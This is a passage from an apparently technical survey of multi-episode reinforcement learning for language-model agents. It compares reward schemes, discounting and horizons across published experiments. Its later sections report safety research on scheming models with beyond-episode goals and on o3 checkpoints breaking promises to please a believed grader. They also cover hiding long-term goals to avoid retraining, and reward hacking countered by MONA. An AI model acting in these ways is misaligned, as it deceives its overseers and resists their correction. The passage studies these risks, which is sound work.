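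The main experiments used Qwen3-4B in three environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a fully visible board. In MineSweeper, it has to open every safe cell on a 6 × 6 board with three hidden mines. The third environment is WebShop, the simulated store. Both LaMer and the ordinary RL baseline used GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same state. The baseline trained on groups of 24 single episodes and LaMer on groups of eight trials, so each LaMer group also had at most 24 episodes.

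| Success within the given number of attempts (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban, GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| WebShop, GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| WebShop, LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

Two more attempts added 2 to 3 percentage points for the ordinary agent and 14 to 30 for LaMer. The ordinary agent gained less partly because it tends to repeat itself. When Jiang and colleagues sampled several runs on the same task, LaMer's action sequences varied more than the ordinary agent's, though less than the untrained model's.

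LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop, but it did better under its own objective, which also gives credit for success on later attempts. With a cross-episode discount factor of 0.6, success on the first, second or third attempt counts for 1, 0.6 or 0.36. The success rates in the table then give LaMer a score of 0.60 on MineSweeper and the ordinary agent 0.54. On WebShop, the scores are 0.79 and 0.74. With these success rates, LaMer would stay ahead in both environments at any discount factor above about 0.36.

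First-attempt success doesn't always fall. With Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer had the higher first-attempt success rate in both environments tested, at 47.7% against 39.1% on MineSweeper and 17.6% against 5.9% on Sokoban.

Jiang and colleagues also varied the cross-episode discount factor. The best value for success within three attempts was 0.6 on Sokoban, 0.9 on MineSweeper and 0.6 on WebShop. MineSweeper probably benefits from a larger value because opening a mine ends the episode but shows where the mine is. The Sokoban and WebShop results are harder to explain from the objective because, leaving aside the discount within episodes, the return at $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 1$ would equal the chance of success within three attempts, the measure used to pick the best value. If 0.6 still did better than larger values, it probably made learning easier, for example by reducing noise in the credit for early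 episodes.

LaMer's advantage carried over to harder versions of the games. It was still ahead by about 10 points on Sokoban with the most boxes tested, and by about 5 on MineSweeper with the most mines. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks of one kind and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL.

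*ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson et al., 2026) also ends each trial at the first success, but its goal is for the model to answer maths and science questions correctly on the first attempt. It trains the model to minimise the expected number of failed attempts before a success. In the two-button problem with unlimited attempts, always pressing the safe button averages 0.67 failures, and trying the other button once before switching to the safe one averages 0.83.

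The gradient of their objective is

$$-\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{failures}] = \sum_{m \ge 1} \alpha_m\, c_m\, \nabla_\theta\, q_m,$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the probability that the model needs attempt $m$, $q_m$ is its chance of success on that attempt, and $c_m$ is the expected number of further attempts if it fails. This formula already assumes that a failed attempt affects later ones only through the fact that it failed, whatever the model wrote. Dao and colleagues also assume that $c_m$ is the same for every attempt. The update then credits each attempt with its own reward alone, as LaMer's return would with a cross-episode discount factor of zero. A failed attempt gets no credit for anything it reveals.

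Retries can still improve training under this rule, because they produce correct answers to questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. With Qwen3-1.7B and seven training runs per method, first-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 13.7% for ReAPO and 11.5% for GRPO. On MATH-500, it was 72.9% for ReAPO and 72.0% for GRPO. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, ReAPO also beat GRPO when GRPO used groups twice as large, and it reached GRPO's best accuracy with 39% fewer generated tokens.

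### Rewarding the final episode

In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their objective as the final episode's reward. Their agents play three episodes per trial and write a reflection after each one. The agents train on single-player tasks as well as Tic-Tac-Toe and Kuhn Poker, a betting game with three cards. In these two games, the hidden task is the opponent's strategy, which stays fixed throughout the trial.

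MAGE rewards each episode for its improvement over the previous one. Episode $n$ earns $R_n - R_{n-1}$, where $R_n$ is its score and $R_0 = 0$. Without a discount, the rewards for the three episodes add up to $R_3$, so the total depends only on the last episode's score. The scheme is potential-based shaping of a final-only reward, with the latest score as the potential.

However, Yang and colleagues trained with LaMer's cross-episode discount factor of 0.6, and the earlier scores then no longer cancel:

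$$R_1 + \gamma(R_2 - R_1) + \gamma^2(R_3 - R_2) = (1-\gamma)R_1 + \gamma(1-\gamma)R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3.$$

At γ = 0.6, the weights on the three scores are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36 for actions in the first episode, so the first score counts slightly more than the last. Actions in the second episode get weights of 0.4 on the second score and 0.6 on the third. The final score alone matters only for actions in the third episode. To keep the final-only objective with a discount, MAGE would have to give a reward of $\gamma R_n - R_{n-1}$ after every episode except the last.

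(The return formula printed in *MAGE* adds the full return of each later episode, which already includes the episodes after it. Taken literally, it counts the last improvement twice for actions in the first episode, and the weights become 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72.)

In the two-button problem with two attempts, this discounted reward gives 0.5 + 0.21γ for testing and 0.6 for playing safe, so testing is better if γ exceeds about 0.48. At γ = 0.6, testing gives 0.626 and playing safe gives 0.600, a much smaller advantage than a true final-only reward would give.

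| Success rate (%) | MAGE | LaMer | GiGPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 67.2 | 60.2 | 41.4 |
| Kuhn Poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 91.4 | 89.8 | 88.3 |
| Sokoban | 77.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| WebShop | 100.0 | 70.3 | 79.7 |

MAGE matched or beat the other methods in all five environments. Its first attempts were often much weaker, as one would expect if early scores matter less. It started at 40.6% on Sokoban and 66.4% on WebShop. On WebShop it reached 100% by the fifth episode, although it was trained with only three.

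These results give the chance of at least one success so far, which can only rise with more attempts, even for an agent that learns nothing from them. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the rise. But the comparison with LaMer is also problematic, because LaMer succeeds on 70.3% of WebShop tasks here, while Jiang and colleagues measured 89.1% within three attempts using a model of the same size. The two set-ups differ in several details, including whether the model reasons in its "thinking" mode, and such details evidently matter as much as the reward.

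Yang and colleagues also ran an ablation that changed only the reward, keeping the three-episode trials. Rewarding improvement gave the best final results. Rewarding each episode for its own score and crediting it with later episodes' scores, as LaMer does, came close on ALFWorld at 89.8%, but WebShop success rose by only about 0.8 points across attempts. Rewarding each episode only for its own score led to some improvement across attempts but lower final success. This is good evidence that the form of the reward matters, though with γ = 0.6 the ablation doesn't test a pure final-episode reward.

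Another ablation supports sharing the hidden task within a group. The agent won 67.2% of its Tic-Tac-Toe games when all the trials in a group faced the same type of opponent, and 54.7% when each group mixed opponent types. A shared opponent type removes some of the luck from the comparison, as in the two-button example with a shared button.

### Counting successes

ORBIT comes closest to an undiscounted version of RL². Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each trial has three episodes, and its reward is the number of successes, with no discount. They ignored the games' intermediate rewards so that games with larger scores wouldn't dominate training.

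Training uses groups of four trials and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Because each trial has a single advantage, an action in the third episode gets credit for a success in the first, which it can't have caused. This adds noise to the update but no bias.

Counting successes also rewards the agent for reusing a solution it has found. In Mastermind, a code-breaking game that Lin and colleagues held out for testing, the agent gets three guesses per episode. An agent that finds the code in the second episode can enter it again in the third episode and score twice, whereas LaMer's rule would have ended the trial after the second.

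The baseline trained on the same five games with a reward for completing a single episode. The table gives success rates in the third episode of two games that neither agent had trained on.

| Unseen game | Untrained model | Single-episode RL | ORBIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Mastermind | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.59 |

The success rate can fall from one episode to the next, unlike the chance of having succeeded at least once. ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode in both games, while the baseline's soon levelled off or fell. Since the games were new, memorised solutions can't explain ORBIT's improvement. Larger models gained most in the third episode, while first-episode success changed little with size and was in some cases lower for the 14-billion-parameter model.

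Lin and colleagues attribute part of the gain to exploration. After a failed first episode, ORBIT visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second, compared with 4.11 for single-episode RL and 1.64 for the untrained model. After two failures, the averages for the third episode were 1.48, 1.27 and 0.94, respectively. By this measure, single-episode RL accounts for most of the increase in exploration, and multi-episode training adds a smaller amount. ORBIT's large lead on Mastermind must therefore come at least partly from choosing more informative actions or making better use of the results.

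Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) separate these two explanations with an experiment in *LatentGym*. They trained Qwen3-8B on sequences of ten related tasks that share a hidden pattern, using GRPO with the sum of the ten rewards. In one environment, the agent must guess a number between 1 and 1,000, but the answers always come from the same small set. Binary search is the best way to start, and an agent that notices the repetition can soon try the earlier answers first.

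| Total reward over ten tasks | Trained on sequences | Trained on single tasks | Untrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number guessing | 5.78 | 3.36 | 2.23 |
| Mastermind | 7.13 | 5.12 | 4.32 |
| Hangman | 6.48 | 5.53 | 3.47 |
| Word ladder | 9.20 | 8.80 | 5.35 |
| Secretary problem | 7.60 | 7.07 | 4.58 |
| Wordle | 6.23 | 3.26 | 2.54 |

In number guessing, the agent trained on sequences earned 75% more reward on the last task than on the first, while the agent trained on single tasks earned 11% less.

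Mittal and colleagues then had one agent play the first few tasks and another take over with the same history in its context. If only the first agent changes, any difference in the later rewards comes from the information it gathered, and if only the second changes, the difference comes from how well it uses that information. In number guessing, replacing the single-task agent with the sequence-trained one raised the later rewards by 0.7% to 17.4% when the replaced agent was the first player and by 13% to 30% when it was the second.

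Training on a sum of rewards taught the agent more about using information than about gathering it, at least in the number-guessing game. The objective may be responsible, since a sum gives the agent only a marginal incentive to give up early reward to explore. But the game also gives the agent little reason to explore on purpose, because solving each task already reveals an answer from the hidden set. The relative size of the two gains varied across the other environments.

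The sequence-trained agents kept some of their advantage on new patterns in familiar environments, earning 26% more total reward on average than agents trained on single tasks. The exception was the secretary problem, where they scored slightly lower (4.31 against 4.43). In environments they hadn't trained on, they beat the untrained model by an average of 14%.

### When every pull earns reward

*When Greedy Wins* trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on a five-armed bandit, using PPO with a critic. Each trial lasted 50 pulls, with a reward on every pull. Before each pull, the model received the number of times it had pulled each arm and the arm's average reward so far.

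The experiments compare three training rewards. The first is the chosen arm's noisy payout. The second replaces the payout with a score for the arm's true average, which removes the noise without changing which strategy is best. Both use a discount factor of 0.95 per pull. The third is 1 if the model picks the same arm as UCB, the standard bandit algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Its discount factor is 0 because UCB's choice depends only on the history so far.

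The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the share of trials in which the agent never pulled the best arm from pull 150 through the final pull, pull 300.

| Agent | Average reward, 50 pulls | Average reward, 300 pulls | Greedy choices, first 50 pulls (%) | Best arm abandoned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
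| Trained on payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 78.3 | 4.7 |
| Trained on true averages | 0.84 | 1.01 | 83.7 | 6.2 |
| Trained to match UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 83.3 | 4.7 |
| Always greedy | 0.91 | 1.01 | 90.0 | 25.0 |

Training raised the model's reward but also made it greedier, meaning that it more often chose the arm with the best average so far. It sometimes stopped choosing the best arm permanently. *When Greedy Wins* attributes this to the rarity of exploratory choices, whose signal is outweighed by that of the many exploitative ones. The imitation reward adds to the problem because UCB becomes greedy as its uncertainty shrinks, so the model can match most of UCB's choices by picking the arm with the best average. The model ended up using a faulty version of the UCB formula, in which the bonus for a neglected arm doesn't grow with the total number of pulls.

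The training objective is a simpler explanation. Training trials last 50 pulls, and over that length an agent that is always greedy earns 0.91 per pull, the same as UCB. The training reward therefore barely favors careful exploration over greedy play. Greedy play does worse only in longer trials, and a discount factor of 0.95 further reduces the weight of distant rewards. At the first pull, a reward on pull 50 has a weight of 0.08.

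The evidence for abandoned arms is also thin. Each figure comes from 64 trials, so 4.7% is three trials and 9.4% is six. UCB's own rate was 4.7%. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the pattern partly reversed. The untrained version abandoned the best arm in 12.5% of trials. Training on payouts lowered this to 7.8%, and training on true averages lowered it to 1.6%. Training on summed rewards can therefore make play greedier, depending on how the model behaved beforehand.

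### Progress as a reward for reasoning

*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang et al., 2025) applies the multi-episode view to a single answer. It splits a model's reasoning into blocks, such as separate approaches to a maths problem, and treats each block as an episode. A good reasoner should be able to give a good answer wherever its token budget runs out.

Cumulative regret is computed by stopping the model after each block of a solution and making it answer at once. It is the gap between the best achievable chance of success and the chance that the forced answer is right, summed over the blocks. Suppose that in one solution the forced answer is right with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 after the four blocks, and in another with probability 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the best achievable chance is 1 after every block, the regrets are 1.5 and 3, whereas a terminal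 reward gives both solutions a score of 1.

The best achievable chance is unknown in practice, so Qu and colleagues add a bonus for *progress*. The bonus for each block is the change in the forced answer's chance of success from before the block to after it. Over a whole solution, these changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one, so the total bonus would be the same for both solutions in the example. The bonus still affects training because the formula holds the earlier blocks fixed and credits each block only with its own change.

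This rewards the agent for gaining information even when the attempt itself fails. In the two-button problem, testing the unknown button raises the agent's expected chance of success on the final press from 0.60 to 0.71, so the test earns an average bonus of 0.11, while a safe press earns none. But the bonus counts only immediate improvement. If an answer requires two clues and neither helps alone, the first clue earns no bonus and can be credited only through the final reward.

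In the reinforcement-learning version, training cuts a solution off at a random block and samples two sets of continuations, one that answers immediately and one that keeps reasoning. It then compares the rewards of both sets as a single group, so continued reasoning gets a positive advantage on average only if it earns a higher average reward than answering immediately.

Qu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models that were already good at maths from earlier training. Their progress bonus raised average accuracy over five benchmarks by 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 and 1.1 points for GRPO with a terminal reward. The methods differ by only about one point, although they describe their gain as two to three times GRPO's. A length penalty, tried on one of the models, lowered its average accuracy by 3.7 points. The progress bonus matched GRPO's accuracy with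 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, but it required extra sampling during training.

The maths problems have no hidden task for the model to discover by acting, so all the progress comes from its own reasoning. Qu and colleagues place their reward between RL², which counts the reward from every episode, and E-RL², which leaves out the reward from exploratory ones. They didn't compare the three on the same problems.

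### What changes together

In most of these experiments, several parts of the recipe change at once.

| Comparison | Episodes or tasks per rollout | Reflections | Cross-episode discount | What earns reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LaMer and GiGPO | 3 and 1 | Only LaMer | 0.6 and none | First success; single episode |
| ORBIT and single-episode RL | 3 and 1 | Neither | None | Success count; single episode |
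| LatentGym, sequences and single tasks | 10 and 1 | Neither | None | Sum of rewards; single task |
| MAGE's reward ablation | 3 in all versions | All versions | 0.6 where later rewards count | Varies |
| LaMer's discount test | 3 in all versions | All versions | Varies | First success |

The first three comparisons measure the combined effect of several changes. An agent trained on single episodes may do badly on later attempts because it has never seen a context that contains its own earlier failures. Jiang and colleagues partly checked this by giving the single-episode agent LaMer's memory of earlier episodes and reflections at test time. Its success rate within three attempts rose from 44.1% to 47.9% on Sokoban and from 55.1% to 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell from 75.2% to 74.0% on WebShop. LaMer was still ahead by 8 to 15 points, so access to the memory explains only a small part of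 the gap, although the single-episode agent had not been trained to write or use reflections.

Reflections matter a great deal in some environments. Jiang and colleagues trained versions of LaMer that kept only the earlier episodes or only the reflections in context.

| Success within three attempts (%) | Sokoban | MineSweeper | WebShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GiGPO with memory at test time | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
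| LaMer, earlier episodes only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| LaMer, reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| LaMer, both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Without reflections in context, LaMer did worse than the ordinary agent on Sokoban but still did much better in the other two environments, which have hidden information. Sokoban has none, so the agent can learn about its planning mistakes from an earlier episode but can't learn new facts about the board. Training over several episodes helped even without reflections when there was something to discover, and ORBIT's results on unseen games are consistent with this.

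These experiments can't show how much of that help comes from rewarding later episodes rather than from practice with several attempts. To separate the two, researchers would have to train the same model on the same three-episode trials, with the same memory and no discount, and change only whether the reward is for the first success, the last episode or the total. Every version would also have to continue the trials after a success, or the amount of experience would differ. LatentGym supports rewards for the total, the final task or the improvement, but Mittal and colleagues trained only on the total and left the comparison to future work.

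## How far ahead the trained learner looks

Discounted meta-RL gives later rewards gradually less weight, and gives no weight to rewards after the trial ends. The usual agentic recipe gives the final score full weight however far away it is, and no weight to anything after the rollout. Trained models don't always follow these patterns. Some explore when their objective gives them no reason to, and some learn to invest in future rewards that their objective was meant to exclude.

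### The weight on future reward

For an action at step $t$ of a run that ends at step $L$, a reward $k$ steps later has the weight

$$w_{\text{meta}}(k) = \begin{cases}\gamma^k & \text{if } t+k \le L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad w_{\text{agent}}(k) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t+k \le L\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agentic recipe's only reward comes at step $L$. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the value of action $a$ after history $h$ under such a reward as

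$$Q^*(h,a) = \sup_{\mu}\; \mathbb{E}^{\mu}\big[R \mid h, a\big],$$

which is the highest expected final score that any continuation $\mu$ can reach. The delay doesn't appear in this formula, so an action 500 steps before the end has the same target as the last one.

| Recipe | Weight on a later reward | Where the weight drops to zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL² | 0.99 per step: 0.37 after 100 steps, 0.007 after 499 | End of the trial |
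| LaMer | 0.6 per episode, plus a discount within episodes | First success or end of the third episode |
| ORBIT | 1 | End of the third episode |
| Kimi-Researcher | An undisclosed γ per step | End of the rollout |
| Usual agentic recipe | 1 | End of the rollout |

An undiscounted objective can cover a shorter horizon than a discounted one. An agent limited to 20 steps gains nothing from a discovery that would only produce a reward at step 100, whereas the first action of a long RL² trial is still credited with 37% of a reward 100 steps later. The undiscounted objective also covers fewer future steps as the agent approaches its limit.

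### Preparation within a rollout

Suppose an agent has to convert 40 files to a new format. Converting them by hand takes 12 steps per file, or 480 in total. The agent could instead spend 200 steps writing a script and then 5 steps on each file, or 400 in total. If the rollout stops at 450 steps and the grader requires all 40 files, only the agent that writes the script can succeed. Training therefore favours writing the script first, even though no files are converted during those 200 steps.

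A discount can reverse this preference. If each converted file earned a reward of 1 on completion and γ were 0.99, manual conversion would return about 7.7 and the script 2.3. With the same reward and no discount, the script would return 40 and manual conversion 37.

With a limit of 500 steps, both methods finish, and a terminal reward gives them the same score. A flat weight therefore rewards preparation only if it improves the final result, and deducts nothing for the time it takes.

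Suppose the agent could also write instructions for whoever maintains the files next. If the grader checks only the files, the instructions don't affect the score. Writing them lowers the score of an agent that is short of steps, but an agent with steps to spare scores the same either way. In that second case, training neither encourages nor discourages the instructions, so the agent's behaviour depends on its pretraining and on habits from other tasks. The same is true of a note that the agent leaves for a later run of the same model. Events after the rollout have zero weight, so training doesn't reward concern for them, but it penalises that concern only when acting on it lowers the score.

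### Exploring with no weight on later episodes

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested what happens when training gives later episodes no weight. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to predict the value of each action and choose the one with the highest prediction. The model faced the same hidden task for several episodes, with a 1 in 30 chance after each episode that a new task would replace it. Their usual cross-episode discount was 0.9, which, combined with the chance that the task ends, gives each episode 87% of the weight of the one before.

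Setting the cross-episode discount to zero meant that information useful only in a later episode earned no credit. In a three-armed bandit, the model still tried different arms, and its reward didn't fall appreciably. In Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes, scores are scaled so that a random agent gets 0 and one that knows the task gets 1. The average score there fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

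Memory affected the grid score more than the discount factor did. When Rentschler and Roberts kept the discount factor at 0.9 but cut the context from 1,024 tokens to 64, the score fell to about zero. So the agent had still learned to use its earlier experience, even though it was trained without credit across episodes.

Some of this exploration would occur even in an agent that maximizes only the next reward. Suppose each arm's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An untried arm has an expected rate of 1/2, while an arm that has failed once has an expected rate of 1/3, so the agent should switch to the untried arm. After a success, the expected rate is 2/3, so the agent should stay, even if another arm might be better. In Frozen Lake, reaching the goal in $t$ steps earns $1/t$. Looking for a shorter route reduces reward now and helps only in later episodes, so it makes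 sense that removing credit across episodes did more harm there.

Rentschler and Roberts propose a different mechanism, which they call *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. Thompson sampling guesses each arm's payout at random from the range the evidence allows, then picks the arm with the highest guess. With little evidence, the guesses vary widely, so the learner tries many arms. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the transformer's value predictions vary with the details of its context in a way that resembles these random guesses. As evidence, they report that the model's choices differed a lot between runs at first and became more consistent as it gained experience.

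The test procedure weakens this evidence. Before each test, the model's context was filled with the results of random actions. Each run started from a different history, so even a deterministic model would have chosen different arms in different runs. If those actions came from the task under test, the model also received information that an agent would normally have to gather itself.

The training data came from random actions too, so the model could learn what exploration reveals without exploring itself. A GRPO agent learns from its own rollouts and may stop trying an option before it discovers its benefit. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language-model agent would keep exploring without credit for later success, though it does show that exploration alone is poor evidence that a model optimizes for later reward.

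### A longer loop around a short-sighted learner

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found the opposite mismatch, in which learners gave up immediate reward for future reward that their objective did not count. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender can improve its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict, instead of by predicting its users better.

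In a simple reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1, so cooperating is worthwhile if the discount factor γ exceeds 0.5. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and an ordinary policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 almost always did.

Krueger and colleagues then put this learner inside *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Its purpose was to tune the learning rate, but it also copies the learners' weights. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner's own updates still used γ = 0.

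Part of the reason is that the outer loop compares learners over more than one step. When a policy-gradient method that maximised summed reward replaced the outer loop, cooperation appeared again, but only if the sum covered more than one step.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer interval between comparisons can't fully explain the cooperation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and that earlier cooperation raises its current reward. Selecting agents by current reward can therefore favour cooperators, even though cooperating now lowers that reward.

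Setting the discount factor γ to zero doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, even without an outer loop, because the same correlation can still mislead the learner. Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with γ = 0. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

Their remedy is to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation to near its original level in most settings, but it didn't work well in a simulated news service. There, population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy and also changed users' interests more.

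These learners were tiny, and the prisoner's-dilemma agent had only one adjustable parameter. Agent training also usually resets the environment between rollouts, so actions in one rollout can't set up rewards in the next. They can if rollouts share a codebase, a memory file or a group of users. Developers also run their own outer loop when they compare checkpoints and keep the best. If they judge a model by how many users return over a month, they select for effects that last well beyond any single rollout.

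### What models choose when asked about delays

Researchers have measured language models' time preferences mostly by offering them hypothetical money. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire with choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The answers are used to estimate a discount rate $k$, and a reward loses half its value after $1/k$ days. Human participants typically have a rate of about 0.013, so a reward loses half its value after 77 days. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days.

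This apparent patience was unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B that it needed results by a deadline of one to five years. It could choose $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only frontier ones, such as the Claude family and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

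Other studies have found similar problems. A consistent chooser should accept a delayed reward more often as the reward grows and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models it tested, including several reasoning models, didn't follow this pattern. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) told models to focus on either the future or the present. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok3-mini came close to adjusting as instructed, and some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more when told to focus on it.

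These answers can't show the effect of a training discount. A factor of 0.9999 per token applies to delays of a few thousand tokens within a rollout, and there is no natural way to convert it into a discount on dollars over months. A model could also have learned to give patient answers from financial advice in its pretraining text.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the training discount or the rollout length of a language model and then measured its time preference. In the closest experiment, by Ayoub and colleagues, models trained with a discount gave shorter answers at about the same accuracy. But a model could learn to reason concisely without valuing delayed benefits any less.

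A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks with different discounts or step limits, then have each copy choose between a small early score and a larger later one. Some of the later scores would arrive after the step limit used in that copy's training.

### Goals that reach past the scored rollout

AI safety researchers worry about a larger mismatch, in which a model pursues goals that extend beyond the span its reward covers. They usually call this span an "episode", and in the standard agentic recipe it is a whole rollout. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes a model that wants a high score on the current episode from a *schemer*, which seeks high scores in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

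In *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of the same work, Carlsmith defines the episode as the period to which the gradient is directly sensitive. A goal that extends past this period is a *beyond-episode goal*, and it can still earn reward. If a company rewards an agent today for decisions that seem likely to raise profits over ten years, an agent that actually pursues long-term profit may score best. The gradient responds only to today's judgement of how those decisions will affect future profits.

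A beyond-episode goal can also arise without such a grader. Carlsmith describes a model that learns to collect gold coins. During training, the goals "get coins now" and "get coins over all time" may lead to the same actions and so earn the same reward. Long rollouts may increase the risk by giving the model more practice reasoning about distant consequences. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to plan over a month is more likely to extend its concern indefinitely than one trained to plan over five minutes, but says this intuition is hard to justify.

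Once a capable model has a long-term goal, training may reinforce it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that such a model will try to keep its influence, partly by behaving in ways that training selects.

The main reason to doubt this outcome is that a long-term goal often has disadvantages within the rollout. A model that spends steps on a later project may fail its current task, and reasoning about the distant future uses tokens. Training then discourages the goal, but may do so only weakly. If the goal lowers the success rate from 70% to 69%, detecting the difference with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 33,000 rollouts with the goal and as many without it. If the goal never changes what the model does in training, the reward doesn't discourage it.

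A model whose only goal is a high score in the current episode may still plan far ahead. Carlsmith points out that limiting a model's goal to the episode is less reassuring the longer the episode is. If scores can be edited afterwards, the model may plan even further ahead, because a model whose goal is to keep its recorded score high would have a reason to protect the record indefinitely.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

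These arguments partly depend on whether models learn to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that they need not. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action, so it can strengthen a habit of fixing bugs without making the model want high scores. Turner's test for a *reward optimizer* is whether the agent reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both.

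On this view, the objective's horizon determines which habits training strengthens, even if the model has no preference about time. A habit of careful preparation could carry over to situations where nobody gives a score. However, language models have already learned about reward and graders from pretraining text, so reinforcement learning can also strengthen reasoning about the grader when that reasoning raises scores.

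Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found evidence of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the model's grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

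| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 |
| Late in the run | 87 | 9 |

Beliefs about the grader changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in the run and by 78 points later. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences, while contrasts between other authorities had fairly stable effects. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed graders raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

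These results show that the models' behaviour depended on what they believed the grader wanted, but leave open how far ahead the models looked. A model would follow the grader if it sought only the current score, but also if it sought to avoid modification so that it could pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition doesn't separate these motives. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by the same research team, the strongest reason to expect resistance to further training is that a model may be pleasing its overseers now for the sake of a later goal. The experiments also didn't vary the reward's timing or discount, so the o3 results can't be attributed to undiscounted terminal rewards.

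*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026) suggests that a model that wants reward might start out caring about reward for all copies of itself, because pretraining text usually refers to an AI as a single entity. Training would discourage this if helping another copy lowered the model's own score. Such conflicts rarely arise when rollouts are isolated, so the broader motive could survive. For near-future models that seek reward, the post tentatively assigns a 55% chance to concern for the current episode only, 25% to broader concern that the model hides or restrains to avoid modification, and 20% to broader concern that it doesn't hide or restrain for that purpose.

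Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) proposes testing how far ahead a model looks by honestly offering it a high reward for misbehaving in an isolated environment. A model that pursues only the current score should accept, even if developers would then refuse to deploy it, while one with longer-term goals has a reason to decline. The main difficulty is that the model may not believe the offer.

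Even if a measurement of how far ahead a model looks is correct right after training, it might not stay correct. Redwood Research argues that if a model mostly wants immediate reward but also has a weak long-term goal, the long-term goal may prevail when the model reflects, because short-term goals give it less reason to preserve them. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises the concern that a long-term goal could arise once in deployment and spread through persistent memory or further training. These are hypotheses about future systems, and neither a training objective's short horizon nor the experiments on reward-seeking rule them out.

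### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Developers can deliberately remove an agent's incentive to prepare for later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested this at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes it possible to get an undeserved reward later. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action only on its immediate reward $r^I$ and an overseer's judgement $r^A$ of how useful the action will be:

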